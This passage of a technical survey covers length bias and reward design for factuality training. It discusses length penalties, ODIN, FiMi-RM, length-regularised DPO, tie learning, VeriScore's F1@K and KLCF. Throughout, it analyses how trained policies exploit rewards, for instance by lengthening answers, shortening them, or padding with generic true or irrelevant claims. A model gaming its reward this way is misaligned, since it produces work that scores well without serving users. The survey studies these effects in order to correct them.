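There is still little research on pooling factuality checkers as a training reward. Most related work pools checkers after the text has been written. For example, *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) combines evidence from several sources and has several language models vote on which claims in a news summary to correct.

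*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) analyses majority voting for choosing among finished answers, assuming the votes are independent. If five judges each accept a hallucinated answer 20% of the time, the majority accepts it 5.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they always make the same errors.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of judges for training, though they apply rubrics that cover more than factuality. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Averaging two judges gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from using each judge alone.

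The score rose to 0.347 when they discarded outputs on which the two judges differed by more than 30% of the rating scale. They replaced each discarded output's reward with the average reward of the remaining outputs in its group, which makes its advantage zero. Unlike subtracting the standard deviation, this doesn't lower the reward for a disputed output. The best version used a different pair of judges and also gave more weight to the more confident judge. It reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

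The gain from discarding outputs may be partly luck. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the score was 0.314 with nothing discarded, 0.273 with 2% discarded, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. Swings this large from such small changes look more like variation between training runs than a real optimum. The researchers also chose the medical threshold on part of the test set. On science questions, the improvement over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

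Liu and colleagues also warn that pooling doesn't remove biases the judges share. Training on any one of the four judges for which they report answer lengths made answers 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as the original model's. Judges that all reward length are unlikely to disagree about it. For one judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

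## Length penalties and length-corrected rewards

If every scorer in a pool favours long text, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias, so some researchers correct the reward for length directly. They developed most of these methods for preference rewards, which usually make outputs longer. Entailment and precision scores usually make outputs shorter, so adding an ordinary length penalty makes outputs shrink faster.

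### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from preference training comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one reply when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful.

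To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, they sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. If training had only made outputs longer, the average reward would not have risen within any bin.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
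| Share of the reward gain found within bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 56% | 60% | 63% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came with extra length. On Stack, the original outputs were already close to the maximum length, so there was less to gain by lengthening them. Few outputs from before and after training shared a bin on WebGPT and Stack, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%, which supports the same conclusion.

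The last two rows show that the reward models greatly exaggerated a mild tendency towards longer answers in the data. The study traces this to a small number of easy training pairs. On most pairs, the reward models never learned to score one answer clearly above the other. On the rest, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when people had preferred the shorter one.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length, 1 − |*L*/*T* − 1|, where *L* is the output's length and *T* is a target length. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting model's outputs to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned rewards, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

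Even if the judges liked longer text, that can't fully explain their choices. Taking the longest of eight samples from the original model produced longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also lengthened outputs on those datasets but lowered the win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach its target length with more descriptive text. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

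### Subtracting a constant times length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount α for each token:

*r*′ = *r* − α*L*

Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty that adds (1 − *L*/*N*)σ to the reward, where *N* is a maximum length and σ is a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation. Apart from a constant, this subtracts σ/*N* per token. On RLCD, it reduced the trained policy's average length from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred its outputs to those of ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. This isn't surprising for WebGPT, where almost the only way to raise the reward was to write longer outputs.

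They also tried correcting the preference data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won about equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the policy's outputs shortened to 148 tokens, below the original model's length, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. But on WebGPT, the correction reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

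Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness of using σ to set the size of the penalty in *ODIN*. The penalty needed to cancel a length bias depends on how reward and length vary together, which changes as the policy changes. They treated α as a constant to tune by trial and error. Their penalty improved win rates at a given length, but less than removing length from the reward model did.

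### Separating length inside the reward model

An early attempt to do this came from Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, who trained two reward models together. One of them, the main expert, should learn what people want, and the other, the bias-only expert, should learn the shortcut. The method multiplies their outputs, which amounts to adding their logarithms, and is known as a product of experts. In simplified form, if Δ_main and Δ_bias are the two experts' score margins for the preferred answer over the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

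−log σ( Δ_main + Δ_bias )

where σ is now the logistic function, which turns a margin into a probability. The main expert learns from a pair in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias), the probability that the two experts together still assign to the wrong answer.

Suppose the main expert initially gives both answers the same score and the bias-only expert scores the longer one higher by 2. The main expert's learning signal is then 0.12 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.88 if they preferred the shorter one, so it learns about seven times as much from the second kind of pair. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only expert and use the main expert alone as the reward.

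This loss has no explicit length term. To steer the second expert toward learning length, Shen and colleagues made it much smaller (560 million parameters compared with 7 billion), gave it a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input. The noise obscures a text's meaning but not its length.

One of the policies started from Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, training with an ordinary reward model lengthened its outputs by 34%, while training with the main expert lengthened them by 14%. Human raters also preferred the policy trained with the main expert, which had a win rate of 57% with ties counted as half.

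The separation was incomplete, though. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. At all four model sizes tested, the bias-only expert's accuracy was less than one point below the main expert's. An expert that accurate has probably learned more than length, so the method may also keep the main expert from learning some real signs of quality.

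ODIN makes length explicit. Its reward model has one shared network with two outputs, or heads, a quality reward *r*_Q and a length reward *r*_L. Their sum has to predict which answer people preferred, and further terms push the heads apart:

loss = ranking loss for (*r*_Q + *r*_L) + λ_L [ |ρ(*r*_Q, *L*)| − ρ(*r*_L, *L*) ] + λ_O |*W*_Q · *W*_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch. The first correlation term penalises any correlation, positive or negative, between the quality head's output and length. The second pushes the length head's correlation with length toward 1. The last term makes the heads' weight vectors, *W*_Q and *W*_L, perpendicular, so that they draw on different parts of the shared network. The loss could also shrink if the quality head's weights all became zero, so the researchers fix the size of both vectors. They use only *r*_Q to train the policy.

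On a test set in which people preferred the longer answer 66% of the time, Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The researchers then trained many policies and compared them at equal average lengths. Above 210 tokens, GPT-4 always scored the policies trained with the quality head highest. Eight college students also preferred these policies at each of three matched lengths.

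But some length bias remained. The quality head was right 82.4% of the time when the better answer was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. This is possibly because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts. A reward can have no correlation with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

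### Fitting a curve

Both the constant penalty and ODIN's correlation terms treat the relation between reward and length as a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small network find its shape. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and leaves its length bias alone. A second network, which receives only a response's length, then learns to predict the reward. Call its prediction *f*(*L*). In the last stage, the reward model trains on

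ranking loss + |ρ( *r*, *f*(*L*) )|

so it has to keep predicting people's preferences while becoming uncorrelated with the fitted curve. The two networks take turns, training for eight steps each, because the curve changes as the reward model improves.

In their example, the reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A constant penalty per token can't correct such a curve. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. With α = 0.01, the penalty exactly cancels the bias of a 100-token answer. A 300-token answer has the same bias of 1 point but loses 3 points to the penalty, so it scores 2 points lower than a 100-token answer of equal quality.

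To compare the methods, Zhao, Cai and colleagues had each reward model label the same 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained a policy on each model's labels with DPO. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, and the last column adjusts the win rate for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Policy's average length in tokens | Length-adjusted win rate |
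|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Constant penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

FiMi-RM came closest to treating the two kinds of pair equally, and its overall accuracy was only 0.4 points below the ordinary model's. On Gemma2-9B, it again had the shortest outputs and the highest adjusted win rate, although it led ODIN by only 1.5 points. The experiments covered DPO and best-of-*n* sampling but not PPO, which can move a policy further from the text the curve was fitted on.

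### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead start from the objective that DPO implicitly solves and add a cost of α per token:

maximise E[ *r*(*y*) − α|*y*| ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where |*y*| is the number of tokens. The best policy has the same form as before, with the length cost included in the exponent:

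π_opt(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp( (*r*(*y*) − α|*y*|)/β ) ÷ *Z*

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β log( π_opt(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*) ) + α|*y*| + β log *Z*

DPO assumes that people prefer the chosen answer *y*_w to the rejected answer *y*_l with probability σ( *r*(*y*_w) − *r*(*y*_l) ). Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same *Z*, which cancels. Ordinary DPO uses the margin

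*m* = β log( π(*y*_w) ÷ π_ref(*y*_w) ) − β log( π(*y*_l) ÷ π_ref(*y*_l) )

and the length-regularised loss is

−log σ( *m* + α(|*y*_w| − |*y*_l|) )

The length penalty thus adds α times the difference in length (chosen answer minus rejected answer) to the margin. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra margin accounts for the part of people's preference that is due to length, which leaves less for the policy to learn.

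For example, suppose people choose one answer over another three times out of four, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO at its optimum would make the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the other's about 59,000 times what it was under the reference model. If the chosen answer is 60 tokens longer and α is 0.01, length accounts for 0.6 of the 1.1, and the factor falls to about 150.

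The term also changes each pair's weight in training. At the start, *m* is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the term and α = 0.01, the weight is 0.35 if the chosen answer is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.65 if it is 60 tokens shorter.

Park and colleagues tested this with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations and Reddit summaries. In the training data, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 for the conversations and 38 versus 35 for the summaries. But ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept answers much closer in length to the original model's.

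Length regularisation also allowed a weaker KL penalty. With β = 0.05, the regularised policies wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by almost 20 points on conversations and almost 15 on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model. This fits the normal model of length drift, in which a correct length term frees KL divergence that the policy can use to improve its answers.

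*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes an answer's likelihood to reduce the influence of length. It reports outputs that are 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance.

### When longer answers really are better

Removing all correlation between reward and length is right only if quality is unrelated to length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues themselves doubt that it is, noting that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones and that some prompts explicitly ask for a long answer.

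The normal model of length drift shows what a full correction removes. The reward is *r* = *q* + *bL*, where *q* is quality and *b* is the bias per word, and *c* is the covariance between quality and length. Fitting a straight line to reward against length gives a slope of

*b* + *c*/σ²

where σ is once more the standard deviation of length. Suppose the bias is 0.003 points per word and longer answers are also better by 0.002 points per word on average. The fitted slope is 0.005, so subtracting it cancels the bias but also removes the credit for useful detail. With σ = 40 words and β = 0.1, a policy trained on the correctly adjusted reward would lengthen its answers by 32 words on average. One trained on the fully decorrelated reward would leave their average length unchanged.

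The accuracy of these reward models can't show how much of the correlation is bias. Accuracy here measures agreement with people's choices, and people may have chosen longer answers because those answers were better or simply because they were long.

A more direct way to isolate the bias is to add ties, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in some irrelevant feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on the group's earlier work, which identified two reasons why DPO learns irrelevant features. The preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with what makes an answer good. Collecting more of the same kind of data solves neither problem.

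In a tie, each answer counts as the winner half the time. If the policy's margin between them is *m*, the average loss is

−½ [ log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*) ]

which is lowest when *m* is zero. Training therefore pushes the policy toward treating the two answers alike. Since quality is the same in both, a tie doesn't push against quality, as removing the whole correlation does.

The push is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), so it is nearly eight times as strong for a margin of 2 as for a margin of 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore first train a policy on the ordinary preferences, then keep only the ties with the largest margins under that policy, positive or negative. Selecting the ties this way requires computing the answers' probabilities but no further training.

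The researchers tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, the safe reply was always the better one, but they had inserted emojis into both replies, usually more into the safe one. They reversed this pattern in the test data. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties, compared with 59.3% with 500 random ties. In a hotel recommendation task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

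Neither task involved length, which would be harder. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to change the irrelevant feature without affecting quality. Deleting emojis leaves the rest of a reply intact, but shortening an answer usually removes something useful, and padding it usually makes it worse.

### Reversing the sign for factuality scores

Entailment and precision scores are often higher for shorter text, so *b* is negative. In the earlier example, where the scorer deducts 0.005 points per word, adding an ordinary length penalty of 0.005 per word would double the drift towards shorter text, while a bonus of 0.005 per word would cancel it.

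The same applies to length-regularised DPO when a factuality score chooses the preferred answers. If the chosen answer is 60 tokens shorter, the usual positive α, here 0.01, raises the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.65, so the policy learns more from it. With α = −0.01, the weight falls to 0.35. If the score counts supported claims, the chosen answers tend to be longer and the usual sign is appropriate. A trainer can check which sign is appropriate before training by comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

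ODIN needs a similar change for a score biased toward short text. Its loss includes a term that pushes the length head toward rewarding longer text, and the sign of that term would have to be reversed. FiMi-RM can fit a falling curve as easily as a rising one, and the bias-only expert in a product of experts can learn a preference in either direction.

However, all three methods retrain the scorer. That is feasible for an entailment classifier but less so for a factual precision score, which may come from a chain of claim extraction, web search and a language model's judgment. For such a score, a trainer could fit a curve of score against length to sampled outputs and subtract it from each score, which would reward a text for being better supported than others of its length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe a related method for preference rewards that fits a local straight line to the rewards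 of responses with similar lengths, without retraining the reward model.

Here too, part of the fitted curve would reflect real differences in accuracy, since GPT-4o's longer biographies were slightly less precise and T5's summaries became shorter partly by dropping unsupported details. A full length correction would offset the penalty for adding such details back.

A length bonus has its own problems, and they depend on how the score combines claims. With the logarithmic entailment reward, each claim adds roughly log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the source supports it. A bonus of *a* per claim changes this to log *p* + *a*, which is positive if

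*p* > *e*^(−*a*)

The bonus therefore sets a minimum level of confidence. With *a* = 0.11, the policy increases its reward by including claims that are at least 90% likely to hold. With *a* = 0.69, the threshold falls to 50%. A copied sentence or a truism loses almost no reward and still earns the full bonus. If the trainer gives the bonus per token instead of per claim, words that make no claim also earn it.

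With factual precision, the bonus can overshoot. Adding a claim with probability *p* to an answer that has *n* claims and precision *P* changes expected precision by

(*p* − *P*)/(*n* + 1)

At a precision of 0.9, adding a guess with a 50% chance of being right lowers expected precision by 0.067 in an answer with five claims, but by only 0.019 in one with twenty. A bonus of 0.02 per claim would therefore make a single guess worthwhile in the long answer but not in the short one. Each further guess lowers precision by even less, so the policy could go from writing too little to padding its answers with guesses. To prevent this, the bonus needs an upper limit, like the one in VeriScore's recall, which stops rising once a text has *K* supported claims.

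A reward for meeting a target length, such as Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward, also has a limit, and it penalises outputs that are too short as well as too long. But it rewards any text of the right length, so a model can pad its output with truisms, which a factuality score does little to discourage.

### Penalising answers for being too short

A trainer can also penalise only the short answers that are likely to be bad. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, did this for models that answer questions about images, including many mathematical questions. Their rewards mainly measured correctness, which doesn't obviously favour short text, but answers became steadily shorter during training, often at the cost of correctness.

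They used a version of GRPO. In each group of answers to a question, they find the length of the shortest correct one, *L*_min, and penalise only the incorrect answers that are shorter still:

penalty = min( *L*_min − *L*, *P*_max )

where *P*_max is a limit on the penalty. Suppose a group has correct answers of 90 and 120 tokens and wrong ones of 60 and 150. The 60-token answer is 30 tokens too short and loses 30 points, or *P*_max if that is smaller. The other three lose nothing. A correct answer never loses points for being concise, and a wrong answer gains nothing by growing beyond 90 tokens.

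With this penalty, response length stayed stable during training while accuracy continued to rise. The best 3-billion-parameter model improved by 9.5% on average across the tests, but that gain reflects all the rewards combined, including one for following the required format.

The rule depends on short answers being wrong. In mathematics, a correct answer has to contain the solution, so the length of the shortest correct answer is a reasonable minimum. Under a precision score, however, a single supported sentence counts as correct. Once the policy writes one, *L*_min falls to the length of that sentence, and the penalty has almost no effect on the very short answers it should prevent.

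A fixed minimum avoids that problem but can cause others. The medical system that Ji, Kwak and colleagues trained largely stopped searching for evidence with a fixed minimum in place. A rule based on the shortest correct answer could work with factuality scores only if "correct" also meant that the answer covers what the question asked for.

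## Adding detail and relevance to a precision reward

A length bonus rewards longer answers even when the extra words add no information. A trainer who wants informative answers can instead reward the number of supported claims. This makes answers longer, which helps only if the added claims are relevant, so the trainer can add a separate reward for answering the question.

### Corrections inside the metric

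As Min and colleagues define it, FActScore doesn't penalise an answer for containing few facts, but the software does. The program that Min (2023) released for computing the score multiplies an answer's precision by

exp(1 − γ/*n*)

if its number of facts, *n*, is below γ. The default γ is 10 facts, or about two sentences. An answer with five facts keeps 37% of its precision, and one with a single fact keeps almost nothing. From ten facts upward there is no penalty.

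Min notes in the documentation that the penalty usually leaves the ranking of models unchanged, unless some models always write very short answers. As a training reward, the penalty would be easy to exploit because it counts all facts, not just supported ones. An answer with five supported facts scores 0.37. Adding five false facts halves its precision but removes the penalty, so the score rises to 0.50.

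VeriScore's *F*₁ avoids this problem by counting only supported claims toward recall. Song and colleagues took the measure, called *F*₁@*K*, from SAFE, the Google-based checker that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *S* are supported and *S* is at most *K*, the formula simplifies to

*F*₁@*K* = 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*)

Adding a claim with probability *p* of being supported then raises the expected score if *p* is greater than *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. Since the score can't exceed 1, adding any claim that is more likely to be supported than not raises the expected score. Beyond *K* supported claims, only precision affects the score, so *K* acts as a target length, measured in supported claims.

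| Answer | Precision | *F*₁ with *K* = 20 | *F*₁ with *K* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 22 claims, 20 supported | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 80 claims, 64 supported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Each column has a different winner, so a trainer who uses *F*₁@*K* as a reward sets a target length by choosing *K*. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims, supported or not, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower target. Either way, *K* depends on which models were compared, and it is the same for a question about an obscure lawyer as for one about a famous hospital.

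Neither correction checks whether a claim is relevant. In the human version of FActScore, annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, which lowered the score as much as an unsupported fact did. They marked roughly one fact in ten to one in six this way, depending on the model. Some of these facts depended on an earlier false statement. Others had nothing to do with the question, especially in answers from PerplexityAI, which often copied search results. The automatic version only judges whether each fact is true, so an irrelevant true fact gets full credit.

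### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues put relevance back as a separate term. If an answer makes *T* claims and the checker supports *F* of them, its reward is

*r* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

where *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the reference model's, and 0 otherwise. An output in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. The 1 is there to avoid division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98.

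Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less to the reward than the one before. Going from 5 claims to 10 adds 0.61λ, while going from 50 to 55 adds 0.09λ.

The relevance term uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which training started, as a judge. The judge writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that or the trained model's answer is better. Its prompt instructs it to ignore length and not to verify facts, which leaves factual accuracy to the precision term.

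The researchers had Llama 4 write 7,000 training questions, using real user prompts and factual questions as examples. One question was how saltwater intrusion barriers protect freshwater aquifers. They had first tried to pick out factual questions from a large set of user conversations, but a language model couldn't do this reliably.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, reasoning about the facts before every answer, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each question. In the second, they used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning with GRPO, sampling four answers per question. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The checker receives only the final answer, not the reasoning.

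The usual loss of detail already appears in the fine-tuning stage, which keeps the most precise of ten answers and so favours short ones. This stage raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

### Pairs of equal length

As an offline baseline, Chen and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on pairs of answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers and took the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that the difference was more than 0.1 and that the lengths satisfied

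|1 − *l*_c/*l*_r| ≤ 0.1

where *l*_c is the length of the chosen answer and *l*_r that of the rejected one. If the rejected answer has 300 words, the chosen one must have between 270 and 330. About 3,700 questions had a suitable pair, and the researchers dropped the rest.

They added the length condition because answers with fewer false statements tend to be shorter, and DPO could learn to write short answers instead of accurate ones. Park and colleagues address the same problem by adding a length term to the DPO loss. Matching answers by length requires no penalty weight, but it needs enough sampled answers to find a close match, and it discards pairs in which the better answer is better partly because it is short.

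The condition seems to have worked. After DPO, answers averaged 25.7 supported claims, slightly more than the original model's 23.5, although the number fell on two of the six benchmarks.

### Results on six benchmarks

The benchmarks range from biographies to questions that people chose because they are hard to answer accurately. Chen and colleagues scored the answers with the original VeriScore, which uses different language models from the training version. They calculated the win rate by having GPT-4o compare each answer with the original model's.

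| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision, but their win rates differ by 16.6 points. Online training explains only part of that difference, because the GRPO reward also included relevance, while the DPO pairs depended only on precision and length. GRPO with a precision-only reward had a win rate of 43.5%. Comparing both models with that run attributes about 6 points of the difference to switching from DPO to GRPO and 11 to adding the relevance reward.

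The GRPO row uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the headline model had no explicit reward for detail.

Win rates also varied by benchmark. The GRPO model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects and concepts, but only 47.1% on Factory-Hard, where the original model's precision was 22.2%. Factory-Hard also had the largest gain in precision, to 54.8%, while supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. A model that knows little about a question can get such results by writing true statements about related subjects, though the benchmark scores alone can't show whether this model did so.

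### What each term contributed

Chen and colleagues then trained with different combinations of the three terms. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, so precision isn't exactly the ratio of the claim counts.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
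| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training with the precision reward alone removed more than half of the unsupported claims and added several supported ones. The trained policy did much better than the original model on both factuality measures, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often.

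Adding the detail term raised precision by almost five points, even though a model that writes more might be expected to use facts it is less sure of. Supported claims rose by eight, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

The claim counts support this explanation. Compared with the precision-only policy, the policy trained for precision and detail made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the additional claims were therefore supported, compared with about 75% of the precision-only policy's claims. The additional claims were probably mostly general statements, such as descriptions of what immigration lawyers do. An 8-billion-parameter model can get these right 95% of the time much more easily than it can eight more specific facts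 per answer.

However, the detail term was very small. For an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, one more claim raises the expected smoothed precision if it has more than a 73% chance of being supported. Setting λ to 0.01 lowers that threshold only to 72%. A claim that is certain to be supported adds 0.0064 to the reward through precision and 0.0003 through the logarithm, so most of the incentive to pad was already in the precision term. Small differences can accumulate over a training run, but the table doesn't include variation across repeated runs, so some of the gap between these two policies may also be due to chance.

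The relevance reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. It also changed the effect of the detail term. With relevance in the reward, adding the detail term at λ = 0.01 produced 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones, so only 66% of the extra claims were supported. Precision fell by one point, and the win rate stayed above 50%. The model seems to have said more about the actual question, with some errors.

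At λ = 0.1, the threshold in the earlier example falls more noticeably, to 65%. The policy made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but its win rate dropped to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable, depending on whether a user wants direct answers or additional related information.

### The limits of a small relevance bonus

The early answer about Leon Wildes, which was mostly about immigration law, shows how strong the incentive to pad can be. If it made 41 claims, all correct, its smoothed precision would be 41/42, or 0.98. A shorter answer with 20 claims, all correct and all about Wildes himself, would score only 20/21, or 0.95.

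A relevance bonus of 0.1 adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. If only the focused answer received the bonus, it would now win, but only with at least 19 of its 20 claims supported. With 18, it would score 0.96 and lose. The bonus therefore helps where the model is accurate on the subject and may fail where it isn't, which would fit the low win rate on Factory-Hard.

It probably works better in training than this example suggests. GRPO compares answers that the same policy wrote to the same question, and these usually differ much less in precision than the two answers about Wildes, so a bonus of 0.1 can often decide which answer scores higher. The policy may then never start writing long digressions.

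Some padding remains even in the answer the paper presents as a good example, a description of Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model had named a founder and given an annual number of emergency visits, both of which the researchers call hallucinated. The trained model left these out and added the hospital's address and its role in the history of insulin coma therapy. But it also gave the address twice, described the founding twice, and wrote that the hospital had changed over the years to meet the city's needs. VeriScore skips statements too vague to check, so sentences like the last one are not penalised.

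### Why precision alone did not shorten the answers

In Chen and colleagues' ablation, the policy trained only on precision made 30.0 supported claims per answer, compared with 23.5 for the original model and 17.5 for the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. They warn that such a policy learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers, but the ablation doesn't show this.

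One possible reason is the smoothing. With it, adding a second claim to a single correct one raises the expected reward if the new claim has more than a 50% chance of being supported, whereas plain precision never rewards the addition.

But smoothing matters mostly for very short answers. The fine-tuned model made roughly 31 claims per answer, judging by its precision, and the precision-only policy made 40. At a precision of 70%, going from 31 claims to 40 raises the smoothed score by only 0.005. Smoothing may therefore explain why answers didn't shrink to a sentence or two, but it can hardly explain why they grew.

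The low starting precision better explains why the answers grew. A new claim raises expected precision if it is more likely to be true than the answer's current average, which was just 56% at the start, so the model could improve by adding facts it knew well. Deleting false claims would improve precision faster, but the model has to recognise them first. The fine-tuned model had also dropped some facts that the original model gave, so it had reliable ones to restore. As precision rises, fewer claims exceed the average, and further training might well have made answers shorter. The ablation can't rule this out, because the researchers trained for only one pass over the questions and kept a KL penalty.

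### A checklist of known facts

A reward that counts supported claims gives equal credit to a fact about the lawyer and a fact about immigration law. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced KLCF, a method that replaces the count with a list of facts that each answer should contain.

The Baidu researchers built the list from the model's own answers. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question, split them into claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant facts from the supported claims. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this reduced about 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of 11. The policy can therefore earn a full recall score by stating what the original model already knew.

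During training, a smaller checker compares the answer with the list and labels each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. This gives two rewards:

recall = consistent ÷ all items

checklist precision = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted)

A third reward, truthfulness, covers claims that aren't on the checklist. It averages the scores a separate model gives every claim in the answer. The researchers trained that model on the supported and refuted claims from the sampled answers, and it was about 83% accurate on a balanced test. In the best version, recall and checklist precision each have a weight of ¼, and truthfulness ½.

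Adding recall to the reward would make padding less effective on the question about Leon Wildes. Suppose a focused answer gets 8 of 11 items right, contradicts one and misses two, with an average truthfulness of 0.85. Its combined factual reward is 0.83. An answer that gets one item right and then discusses immigration law, with an average truthfulness of 0.95, earns 0.75. Without recall, the padded answer would score higher, because truthfulness and checklist precision don't depend on how much of the question an answer covers.

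KLCF adds a preference reward with a weight of 0.1 to keep the text readable. The researchers didn't want to tie the policy to its starting point with a KL penalty, because they trained from a pretrained model that wasn't yet an assistant. In a separate experiment with an instruction-tuned model, they replaced the preference reward with a KL penalty, and precision and recall still rose.

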